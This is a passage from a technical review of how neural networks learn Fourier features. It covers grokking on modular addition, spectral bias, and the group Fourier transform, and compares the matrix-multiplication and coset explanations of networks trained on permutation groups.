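### Grokking in three stages

He and colleagues also use this competition to explain grokking, including the distorted Fourier solution they found during memorisation. They trained on 75 per cent of the table with strong weight decay. In the memorisation stage, the network first learned training pairs (a, b) whose mirror image (b, a) was also in the training set, while its accuracy on the remaining training pairs fell to zero. It learned those pairs later.

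By the end of this stage, held-out accuracy was about 70 per cent, but the network had not really generalised. The two inputs share their weights, so the network gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer, and about three quarters of the held-out pairs had their mirror image in the training set. The network failed completely on the other held-out pairs.

In the second stage, the loss kept pushing the weights up while weight decay removed the weaker frequencies, and the held-out loss dropped sharply. From around step 10,000, the training loss was so low that weight decay dominated. The weights then shrank, and accuracy rose slowly to 100 per cent.

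This account is based on measurements. The theorems assume training on the complete table, which leaves no unseen examples to generalise to, so they cannot predict how long the delay lasts or show that weight decay must end it.

### Deriving the waves from the data

Wang and colleagues object that the analysis by He and colleagues starts by writing the weights as waves, and so assumes that waves are the right description. Wang and colleagues instead try to derive the waves from the training data.

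Probability signatures are matrices, one for each value of a, that record how often each b occurs with each answer c. When the weights are small and the complete table is available, the leading part of the gradient depends on the data only through these matrices. For modular addition, the matrix for a is a cyclic shift by a, up to a constant. All these shifts have the waves of the DFT as eigenvectors. They share no other set of eigenvectors, because the eigenvalues of the shift by one are all different.

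Writing the training equations in terms of these waves separates them by frequency, and a similar race follows. Weight decay adds a threshold, so a neuron grows only if one of its frequencies starts growing rapidly before the decay shrinks the neuron to near zero.

This succeeds as a derivation of the basis. Waves follow from the data and the form of the gradient, so nobody has to guess that they are relevant. The objection to He and colleagues is weaker, though, because any weights can be written as waves, and knowing in advance that this would help doesn't make a proof less valid.

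The derivation is less convincing about why one frequency dominates. Wang and colleagues show that, in the simplified equations, the fastest frequency dominates as its amplitude goes to infinity. But those equations hold only for small weights, so the approximation fails in the limit the proof relies on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may not hold throughout training.

They therefore compared the simplified equations with real training from the same starting weights, using p = 7 and 50 neurons. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93 per cent of these. This is much better than guessing, which would be right about a third of the time because there are only three frequencies, but the problem is tiny. In larger networks, the simplified gradient still pointed in nearly the same direction as the true one, with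 a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

The theory also predicts which activations should work, because the leading term depends on the activation's curvature at zero. Tanh and linear activations have no curvature there, and networks using them generalised poorly, while networks with squared activation worked well. ReLU networks also worked, but ReLU has a corner at zero, so the derivation does not apply to it.

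Wang and colleagues extend their result to incomplete tables and bound the error that the missing entries cause. For most activations, part of this bound is proportional to the size of the weights, while the useful part of the gradient is proportional to the square of that size. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee that the useful part is larger than the error when the weights are very small, even though the rest of the theory requires small weights.

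Their approach can also suggest a basis for other tasks. They tried it on XOR, which compares two numbers' binary digits and returns a 1 wherever they differ. For the numbers 0 to 63, the method predicts 64 patterns of +1 and −1, known as the Hadamard basis, and training did produce neurons dominated by single patterns. This was a fairly easy test, since XOR has the same kind of symmetry as modular addition and mathematicians already knew its basis. The method needs matrices with shared eigenvectors, which do not exist for operations where the order of the inputs matters.

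### From the theorems to the dissected networks

The table compares the main assumptions with the training of Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

| | Training data | Activation | Starting weights | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morwani and colleagues | Complete table | Squared | Not relevant | L₂,₃ norm, shrinking to zero |
| Li and colleagues | Complete table | kth power | Not relevant | L₂,ₖ₊₁ norm, shrinking to zero |
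| He and colleagues | Complete table | Squared | Very small, with one frequency per neuron or equal amplitudes | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Complete table, or part of it with an error bound | Smooth and curved at zero | Very small | Ordinary weight decay |
| Nanda and colleagues' transformer | 30 per cent of the table | ReLU, plus attention | Ordinary random weights | Ordinary weight decay |

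Squared activation is probably the least troubling of these assumptions, because trained ReLU networks still perform well when their activation is replaced with a square. Training on the complete table is a larger departure from the networks that have been reverse-engineered, most of which had to generalise from part of it. The role of weight decay also remains unclear. In Wang and colleagues' experiments at p = 113, networks without weight decay memorised and never generalised, as their threshold would suggest. Gromov's networks generalised without it, but they used a different loss function.

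Theory has covered even less of training after the early stage. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) studies a family of problems that includes a close relative of modular addition. It gives exact formulas for the loss in several limiting cases, but a complete solution only for a simpler problem, learning an identity matrix.

The clearest mismatch is in the number of frequencies. The margin theorem requires all of them, and networks with one hidden layer and no embedding matrix do learn them all. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five out of 56, in line with the logarithmic growth McCracken and colleagues found. The number also depends on the learning rule. At p = 31, with 15 frequencies available, Sager and colleagues needed an average of 6.7 to recover 95 per cent of a network's accuracy under standard training, and 9.3 when a feedback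 controller steered the output during training. A criterion based only on the best possible network cannot explain that difference. Nor do any of these theorems explain why adding an embedding matrix reduces the number to a few.

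## Spectral bias: the order in which networks learn frequencies

Nothing in these theorems favours low frequencies over high ones, but when networks fit curves, they usually learn the slowly varying parts first. Researchers call this tendency spectral bias or the frequency principle. It doesn't apply to modular addition, where "frequency" has a different meaning, so it doesn't help predict a network's key frequencies there.

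In modular addition, a wave runs over tokens in an order the analyst chooses. In curve fitting, the network receives the input x as a number, so 0.50 and 0.51 are almost the same input even before training. The frequency of the learned function is the number of cycles its output completes as x increases by one. A function of many inputs, such as an image classifier, has a frequency along each of them. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) calls this the response frequency, to distinguish it from image frequency, which measures how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A photograph of a brick wall has high image frequencies, while a classifier has high response frequencies if a slight change to the photograph can change its answer.

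### The first experiments

Two groups found the bias at almost the same time, in 2018. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network fitted the lower frequencies first when all the waves had the same amplitude. It also did so when the amplitude rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50, so it was not just fitting the waves that contributed most to the loss first.

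In *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) trained a tanh network on the curve sin x + 2 sin 3x + 3 sin 5x, rounded to the nearest even number. This network also learned the waves from low to high frequency, although the highest-frequency wave was the strongest. The order was hard to see when the initial weights were very large. On another curve, they compared initial weights with standard deviations of 0.1 and 10. With the larger weights, the network's output fluctuated wildly before training, and many of these fluctuations remained between the training points even after the network had fitted those points.

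Spectral bias is harder to test on images because the number of possible frequencies grows exponentially with the number of pixels. In their 2019 follow-up, Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each image's label with a weighted average of the labels of similar images. They used this average as the low-frequency part of the target and the remainder as the high-frequency part. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, including the standard image classifier VGG16, fitted the low-frequency part faster.

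Not every method that improves a solution step by step learns low frequencies first. The same paper compares a network with the Jacobi method, a classical technique of this kind for solving equations. On one physics equation, the network removed its low-frequency errors first, while the Jacobi method started with the high-frequency ones.

### Why low frequencies usually come first

The standard explanation follows the errors on the training points. Let eᵢ be the network's output at point i minus the target. A gradient step that corrects the output at one point also moves the outputs at other points, because they all depend on the same weights. Let Kᵢⱼ measure this coupling. It is the dot product of two gradients, those of the outputs at points i and j with respect to the weights. For squared loss and very small steps,

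deᵢ/dt = −η Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ eⱼ

where η is the learning rate. The matrix K is called the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network, the weights need to move so little that K stays nearly constant. We can then split the errors into components along the eigenvectors of K. A component c with eigenvalue λ satisfies dc/dt = −ηλc, so

c(t) = c(0) e^(−ηλt)

and the components with the largest eigenvalues disappear first.

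If the inputs are evenly spaced around a circle and K depends only on the angle between two points, each row of K is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of K are therefore again the waves of the DFT, and the DFT of the first row gives their eigenvalues, as *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (2021) explains. If nearby inputs are strongly coupled and the coupling falls off smoothly with distance, most of that row's power is at low frequencies.

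Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out the eigenvalues for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. For even frequencies k of 2 or more, they are

λₖ = 2(k² + 1) / (π²(k² − 1)²)

which falls roughly as 1/k². (This is for neurons without bias terms, the constants that networks usually add to each neuron's input. Without them, the eigenvalues of odd frequencies above 1 are zero and the network cannot represent those frequencies at all. Adding bias terms fixes this.)

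Take the target cos 4θ + cos 14θ, and suppose the network initially outputs zero. The formula gives λ₄ = 0.0153 and λ₁₄ = 0.00105. The remaining error in each wave is then:

| ηt | Frequency 4 | Frequency 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 47% | 95% |
| 196 | 5% | 81% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 35% |
| 2,850 | Almost 0% | 5% |

When the error at frequency 4 has fallen to 5 per cent, most of the error at frequency 14 remains. Reducing the frequency 14 error to 5 per cent takes about 15 times as long.

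Basri and colleagues trained a real network on a sum of waves at these two frequencies. It fitted the lower one after 50 epochs and the whole curve only after about 22,000, a ratio of 440 rather than the predicted 15. This is a poor test of the formula because they present it as an illustration and don't state a common error threshold for the two times. In a better, systematic test, they measured how long networks took to reach a 5 per cent error at each frequency. The time grew roughly as k² for shallow networks and for networks with five and ten hidden layers, with fitted exponents between 1.94 and 2.15. The theory predicted this growth well in these ordinary networks, even though it assumes extremely wide ones whose weights barely move.

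### What changes the strength of the bias

Whether the k² rule holds depends on the network and the data. According to *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020), the time to learn frequency k grows as k³ for inputs spread over a sphere, and deep networks learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5. In *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026), the highest frequency the network has learned after n steps grows only as n^(1/4), so doubling it takes 16 times as many steps.

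The activation function also affects spectral bias. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) analysed networks in which only the output weights change. With ReLUs, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as the fourth power of the number of neurons. They also tested a "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. If the Hat's width shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, the ratio stays bounded, so the network should learn all frequencies at similar rates.

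One experiment tested whether the activation function affects spectral bias by training networks with 8,000 neurons on sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x. The ReLU and tanh networks learned the waves from lowest to highest frequency, while the Hat network showed no such order. But the Hat network's initial weights were eight times larger than those of the other two, and large initial weights alone can hide the bias. The accompanying theory is good evidence that the activation matters, but this experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

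Changing the input encoding can also remove the bias. *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (2020) replaces the input x with sines and cosines of x at a range of frequencies. This raises the kernel's eigenvalues at high frequencies, so the network learns components it would otherwise hardly learn.

### Image classifiers

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured response frequencies in modern image classifiers in two ways. First, they added a wave to the training labels and checked whether the network learned it. The wave moved some probability from the correct class to the others, by an amount that oscillated with the norm of the vector of pixel values. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fitted low-frequency waves almost immediately but had not fitted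 the highest-frequency ones after 250 epochs.

In the second method, which leaves the labels unchanged, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues blended one image gradually into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and took the DFT of the network's outputs along the path. They did this for 200 pairs of images within each CIFAR-10 class and 200 for every pair of classes. During training, the outputs came to vary more rapidly on paths between classes but more slowly on paths within a class. This difference was larger in more accurate networks.

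Describing training as a steady move from low to high frequencies is too simple, because a good classifier's output must change sharply at the boundary between cats and dogs but hardly at all between two cats. An average over all inputs would hide this difference.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also added waves to the labels, each varying along a particular direction in image space. Networks learned these waves most easily along directions with low image frequencies, which are common in natural photographs. This suggests that the bias depends partly on the data.

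### A bias towards the main directions in the data

The eigenvalue explanation already allows for this, since it refers to the kernel's eigenvectors, which are waves only for some kinds of data. *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks* (2020) therefore used the name "eigenvector bias". Three papers from 2026 extend this idea.

In *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) prove that, for suitable initial weights, the kernel becomes proportional to a matrix of similarities between the network's responses to different inputs in the limit of very wide and very deep networks. If the layers barely alter these similarities, the matrix's eigenvectors are the main patterns of variation in the dataset, and the network learns along the strongest patterns first.

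Their example uses inputs made of sine features whose frequencies are scattered around a value μ with standard deviation σ. The eigenvalue at frequency ω is then proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²)

With μ = 0, this gives the usual preference for low frequencies. With μ = 10 and σ = 4, the eigenvalue at frequency 10 is about 11 times the eigenvalue at frequency 0, so the network should learn the higher-frequency wave first. This kernel-based prediction applies only while the kernel stays fixed during training.

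*The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay, 2026) studies networks that take a curve as input and output the solution of an equation. If the model is a single matrix, its error at frequency k shrinks with training time t as e^(−σₖ²t), where σₖ² is the variance of the frequency-k component across the training inputs. The model therefore learns all frequencies at the same rate if their variances are equal, but if the variance falls as k⁻⁴, it learns frequency 10 at one ten-thousandth of the rate of frequency 1.

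They also found that a common way of measuring spectral bias can make a network appear biased when it isn't. In ordinary nonlinear networks without a built-in Fourier transform, the error left after training was about the same at every frequency, but the correct solutions had much smaller amplitudes at high frequencies. Suppose the error is 0.01 everywhere and the solution has amplitude 1 at frequency 1 and 0.01 at frequency 10. The relative error is then 1 per cent at the low frequency and 100 per cent at the high one, even if the network learned both at the same rate.

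This might affect some of the early results on images, because Xu and colleagues used relative errors and low frequencies dominated their image data. It cannot explain the experiments in which amplitude increased with frequency, because an equal error at every frequency would have made the high frequencies look better learned.

Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, extend the theory beyond neural networks to models that sum fixed functions and train only the coefficients. They distinguish two reasons such a model may do badly at a high frequency. The fixed functions may be unable to represent the wave, in which case further training will not help, or the model may be able to represent it but learn it slowly. They prove conditions under which the lower of two frequencies is learned first, and note that these conditions do not always hold. Errors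 at different frequencies can also affect one another during training, because waves are usually not eigenvectors of the model's kernel.

### Why the bias does not predict key frequencies

Modular addition with one-hot inputs has no low frequencies for a network to learn first. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed adds numbers modulo p = 113 and uses key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we rename the numbers so that 8 becomes 1, 16 becomes 2, 24 becomes 3 and so on, wrapping around at 113, every correct sum remains correct. For example, 8 + 16 = 24 becomes 1 + 2 = 3.

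Renaming the numbers changes the frequencies of the weights without changing the weights themselves. Each old number is 8 times its new name, modulo 113, so a wave of frequency k in the old names has frequency 8k in the new ones. Since 8 × 14 = 112, and frequencies 112 and 1 are equivalent, the wave of frequency 14 now completes a single cycle over the list. The key frequencies become 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36. The network still does the same task, and neither set of names is more correct than the other.

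If p is prime, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant leaves the addition table unchanged and rearranges the frequencies, and some constant turns any given nonzero frequency into any other. With a composite modulus, this is not always possible. Modulo 66, frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, and no multiplication that preserves the table turns it into frequency 1, which repeats only after 66. A network could therefore treat these two frequencies differently, but because of the factors each shares with 66, not because one is lower.

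The argument applies to training only if the training method also doesn't depend on the names. One-hot vectors are all equally far apart, and the initial weights for every number usually come from the same random distribution. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that when a two-layer network with squared activation is trained by gradient descent, renaming the inputs and outputs in any way before training gives the same distribution of networks as renaming them afterward. With a prime modulus and a random training set, every frequency therefore has the same chance of being learned.

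A single run can still favour some frequencies because of the part of the table it trains on and the lottery among starting weights that He and colleagues described. These effects should average out over many runs, and McCracken and colleagues did find all frequencies about equally common at the prime modulus 89.

The eigenvalue explanation leads to the same conclusion. Averaged over random initial weights, the kernel for one-hot inputs can depend only on which numbers are equal, so it cannot cause the network to learn one frequency before another. This resembles the case where Ainslie and colleagues gave every wave the same variance.

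There is a further problem with applying the explanation here. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that any method with a fixed kernel and this symmetry needs a constant fraction of the whole table, however large p is, to generalise. With less, its expected squared error is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. The reason is that such a method must cope equally well with every scrambled version of the table, and most of these have no simple pattern. (The theorem concerns squared error. Whether a similar limit holds for the share of wrong answers is still open.)

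In those experiments, the kernel barely changed while the network fit the training data, then changed greatly. This suggests that networks that grok learn their useful waves after the fixed-kernel approximation stops being accurate.

The symmetry does not hold if the network receives each number as a quantity, or as a point on a circle in the usual order. It also does not hold for ordinary text, where numbers are not interchangeable. Some language models trained from scratch rely on low frequencies.

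### Using spectral bias in reverse-engineering

Before using spectral bias to make a prediction, a reverse-engineer needs to know whether the network's inputs have a natural distance between them. Continuous inputs do. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) explains that for yes-or-no inputs, the closest thing to a low frequency is a parity of only a few inputs. Networks tend to prefer these simpler functions. Interchangeable tokens have no natural distance between them, so an apparent preference for low frequencies may only reflect how the analyst ordered the tokens.

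When there is a natural distance between inputs, spectral bias helps predict which parts of a function a network will learn early. Rahaman and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two kinds of handwritten digit after adding a wave to the labels. If the wave had a high frequency, the error against the clean labels dipped early in training, when the network had learned the digits but not yet the wave. A checkpoint from that dip is a good place to start looking for the parts of the network that recognise digits.

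Spectral bias reveals little about the steps of a network's computation. Response frequency describes how outputs depend on inputs, so two networks that compute the same function have the same response frequencies even if their internal steps differ. For example, a Clock and a torus network can give nearly identical scores but multiply their inputs in different places. The kernel explanation also omits these steps because its equation tracks only output errors.

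Spectral bias can also make an ablation misleading. When Rahaman and colleagues randomly shifted the weights of a trained network, the high frequencies in its learned function degraded most. If a researcher damages a component and the network loses only its fine distinctions, that component may have had no special role in making them, since general damage could have the same effect. Random changes of the same size elsewhere in the network would be a useful control.

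## Multiplication, permutations and other operations beyond addition

The DFT suits modular addition with the numbers in their usual order, but that order can completely hide the waves in multiplication. No order reveals all the waves for permutations, so researchers need a more general transform.

### Multiplication as addition of exponents

Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through all the nonzero numbers:

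| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Starting from exponent 0, the powers of 3 modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The next power is 1 again, so the exponents wrap around at 6. To multiply two numbers, we add their exponents. For example, 2 has exponent 2 and 6 has exponent 3, so their product has exponent 5, which corresponds to the number 5. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. A network can therefore multiply nonzero numbers modulo 7 using the Fourier procedure for addition modulo 6. Only zero needs separate treatment, because it is not a power of 3.

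Suppose a network does this and stores the cosine and sine of 2πe/6 for the number with exponent e. If we list the numbers in order of exponent, as 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, all the power is at frequency 1. If we list them from 0 to 6, with zero stored as 0, the combined power of the cosine and sine is 7 at each of the frequencies 1, 2 and 3. A classical result about Gauss sums shows that the power is also equal across all nonzero frequencies for every other prime modulus and every non-constant wave over the exponents. So a network could multiply using exact waves over the exponents, and a DFT in the usual order would show no peak.

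The choice of base also matters, because its powers must include every nonzero number. The powers of 2 modulo 7 are 1, 2, 4 and then 1 again, which misses half of them, although *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) states that any number other than 1 will do. Among bases that work, the choice affects which frequency has the peak. In Xu's network for multiplication modulo 97, the main peak was at frequency 29, but another base would put it at frequency 1, since 29 and 96 have no common factor.

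AlquBoj and colleagues also show that the order of the numbers can affect whether the network itself generalises. Their two-layer network generalised on both addition and multiplication when it learned a separate embedding for each number, but only on addition when it received its inputs as plain quantities, with the usual order built in.

AlquBoj and colleagues then took the DFT of the learned embeddings and found clear peaks for addition and multiplication but a more diffuse spectrum for division. They suggest that this shows the limits of periodic encoding. However, dividing by a number subtracts its exponent, so waves over the exponents suit division as well as they suit multiplication. Taking the DFT in the usual numerical order would hide such waves, but this does not seem to explain the difference, because it would hide them for multiplication too. The multiplication peaks were clear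 even though the paper describes no reordering.

The wrong order is therefore a good explanation for the weaker peaks for division only if they treated the two operations differently. If they reordered the numbers for both, the weaker peaks are real. Xu's results make this plausible. Reordering turns division into subtraction, and the leading directions for subtraction also peaked at several different frequencies. Repeating the DFT in exponent order for both operations would help settle the question.

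### From waves to matrices

Addition modulo p and multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime both form groups. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into a third. One element, the identity, leaves the others unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it.

The 120 permutations of five objects also form a group, called S₅. To combine two permutations, we carry out one after the other, and the order matters. Starting from ABC, if we swap the first two letters and then the last two, we get BCA. If we swap the last two before the first two, we get CAB. Adding angles gives the same result in either order, so points on circles cannot capture this group.

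Matrices can represent operations that depend on order, such as composing permutations, because matrix multiplication also depends on order. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g of a group so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For addition modulo p, the representation for frequency k assigns to each number x a rotation by 2πkx/p.

A representation is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller independent blocks. Permutations of five objects can be represented by 5 × 5 matrices that rearrange five coordinates. This representation is reducible, because a list of five equal numbers stays the same under every permutation. Removing that direction leaves an irreducible representation by 4 × 4 matrices, called the standard representation. The sign representation, also irreducible, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.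 S₅ has seven irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6.

The group Fourier transform takes a list f, with one number for each element, and computes

F(ρ) = Σ f(g) ρ(g⁻¹), summed over all elements g

for each irreducible representation ρ. (Some authors also divide by the number of elements.) The result is a matrix of coefficients instead of a single coefficient. The seven matrices for S₅ have 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120 entries, so the transform again replaces 120 numbers with 120 others. For modular addition, it is the ordinary DFT.

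### Multiplying matrices or tracking positions?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine group elements as follows:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

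When c is the right answer, the matrix in step 3 is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. In the standard representation of S₅, the trace is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, and the closest wrong answers, which differ from it by one swap, score 2. For modular addition, the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the procedure Nanda and colleagues described is a special case of this one.

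Chughtai and colleagues tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained on S₅. The network used the sign and standard representations, and their traces explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, 16 for the standard matrices and one for the sign. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard matrix of ab raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, above the 4.79 expected from uniform guessing.

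However, that part accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance of the neurons that used the standard representation, while parts that depended on a alone or b alone accounted for 77 per cent. The evidence shows that the network needs functions of ab from this representation, but it does not show how a layer of ReLUs would multiply two 4 × 4 matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the networks track where each permutation moves objects. The permutations in S₅ that leave the object in place 1 form a subgroup, a smaller group inside S₅. Those that move it to place 5 form a coset of this subgroup, a shifted copy of the same size.

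A pair of neurons can check whether ab belongs to this coset. Suppose b moves the object in place 1 to place m, and a moves whatever is in place n to place 5. If b acts first, the object ends up in place 5 exactly when m = n. The first neuron assigns a different value to each place, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and its input is the value of n minus the value of m. This is zero when m = n and nonzero otherwise. The ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects the cases where the first neuron's input is negative.

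When either neuron is active, the object has not gone from place 1 to place 5, so the output weights can lower the logits of every answer that moves it there. Neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final place are enough to identify the permutation.

To test this, Stander and colleagues calculated the ratio of how much each neuron's input varied within cosets to how much it varied overall. For each neuron, they tried every subgroup (156 for S₅) and kept the lowest ratio. It was below 1 for more than 99.2 per cent of neurons and below one millionth for the vast majority. With so many subgroups to choose from, a ratio slightly below 1 would mean little, but ratios below one millionth are very unlikely to occur by chance.

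Stander and colleagues also intervened on 128 networks trained on S₅. Reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions to the hidden layer left accuracy at 100 per cent, while reversing only one reduced it to zero. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which allows one neuron to replace two, lowered the loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts this improvement, and they argue that the matrix account does not.

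### Why the spectrum could not settle the dispute

The group Fourier transform gives nearly the same result for a neuron that tracks one object and a neuron that stores part of a standard representation matrix. For example, the function that is 1 for permutations that move an object from place 1 to place 5, and 0 for all others, is one entry of the 5 × 5 permutation matrix. Apart from a constant of 1/5, this function belongs entirely to the standard representation. Both neurons therefore produce a peak at that representation.

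The logits do not distinguish the two accounts either. Suppose a network scores c by counting the objects that ab and c send to the same place. This count equals the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which is one more than the trace of abc⁻¹ in the standard representation. Counting cosets and multiplying matrices therefore give the same logits up to a constant. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between shared cosets and traces, and conclude that most of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues fits both accounts.

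They also report that they could not find matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. However, cosets do not fully explain the spectra. Many subgroups of S₅ have cosets whose Fourier transforms spread over several irreducible representations, so a network could track cosets without each neuron specialising in one representation.

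Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier accounts described individual neurons correctly but did not fully explain how they work together. For the standard representation, both accounts omitted that all 25 combinations use the same five values for the places. The representation permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and projecting these vectors onto one direction gives the five values.

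With shared values v, we can work out the total score. Up to a constant and an overall scale, the logit for answer c is

−Σ ReLU(v(π(m)) − v(m)), summed over the five places m

where π is the permutation a⁻¹cb⁻¹. If c = ab, then π leaves every place alone and the score is 0. For any other answer, π sends at least one place to a place with a higher value, so the score is negative. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the best wrong answer is always 2 behind. The score depends on a, b and c only through π, so the right answer has the same lead for all 14,400 input pairs.

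### Comparing explanations by proof

Wu and colleagues used this symmetry to turn their explanation into a guarantee of accuracy. Their program takes a network's weights and an explanation of them, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then computes the right answer's lead in the idealised network. It needs only one input pair for this because the lead is the same for every pair. Next, it bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead exceeds this bound, the real network must answer correctly. A wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false, and the program's steps can serve as a formal proof.

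They applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅:

| Basis for the guarantee | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Shared values | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets alone | 0% | Not given |

The 50.4 per cent is an average across networks. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for roughly half of them and zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not follow the explanation. In some, the neurons did not share the same values, and others lacked some of the required combinations.

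Attempting proofs had an advantage over spectral evidence because it exposed a difference between the networks that could be explained and those that could not. In all the networks examined, including the unexplained ones, neurons specialised in one representation and were nearly constant on cosets, so testing for these two properties had missed the difference.

A high guarantee strongly supports an explanation, but the zero for cosets is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that nobody has found a good way to turn the coset explanation into a proof. That explanation does not specify which values the neurons use, so the program has to use worst-case assumptions about them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been stricter than necessary.

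They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that they knew did not fit the coset account, and the results went in the same direction as before. Passing these interventions therefore does little to confirm an explanation, though failing them can still count against it.

### Which representations does training select?

He and colleagues proved that neurons trained on modular addition each specialise in one frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* extends this result to every finite group. Starting from random weights, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if the two differ.

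Under the theorem, each neuron's coefficient matrix also shrinks to rank one. A 4 × 4 coefficient matrix generally has 16 free entries, but a rank-one matrix is determined by two vectors, as the product of a column and a row. The neuron's response to one input g then has the form uᵀρ(g)v, for fixed vectors u and v. Wu and colleagues found this form in trained ReLU networks. They also found that some of the vectors came from a small set that the representation permutes, which is why the neurons were constant on cosets. The theorem doesn't restrict the vectors in this way, so it doesn't explain why the neurons were constant on cosets.

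Its assumptions resemble those of the proofs for addition, except that training first adjusts only the directions of the weights and then only their scale. The convergence result applies to a simplified loss, and the proof shows that training on the real loss stays close to training on the simplified one only over a limited time. For groups in which the order of multiplication matters, the claim that the trained network answers every pair correctly is based on experiments.

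The same paper reports that neurons trained on permutations of four objects learned high-dimensional representations more often than low-dimensional ones. It attributes this to random starting weights, which put more power into representations with more coefficients. By contrast, Chughtai and colleagues found that across 50 networks trained on S₅, the sign and standard representations were the most common, and no network learned the six-dimensional one.

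These results do not necessarily conflict, because the first is a count of neurons and the second is a count of networks whose logits use a representation. The networks also had different activation functions. For ReLU networks, Wu and colleagues suggest that a representation's popularity depends on how many neurons a complete circuit needs. The standard representation needs at least 25, whereas the other four-dimensional representation needs 100 because the smallest set of vectors that it permutes has ten members. Ranking the representations by the size of this set gives the order of popularity that Chughtai and colleagues observed, whereas ranking them by dimension alone does not.

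### Multiplication without inverses

Both the matrix account and the coset account depend on inverses, which do not always exist when the modulus is composite. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12, so 3 has no inverse. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the multiplication table modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11.

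Chen and colleagues sorted the 165 numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Within each class, multiplication forms a group with its own identity. For example, the numbers modulo 15 whose greatest common divisor with 15 is 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Their identity is 6, since 6 × 3 = 18 = 3 and 6 × 12 = 72 = 12, and 3 and 12 are inverses, since 12 × 3 = 36 = 6. They propose that the network first identifies the class of the product and then uses these local inverses to score the answers in that class.

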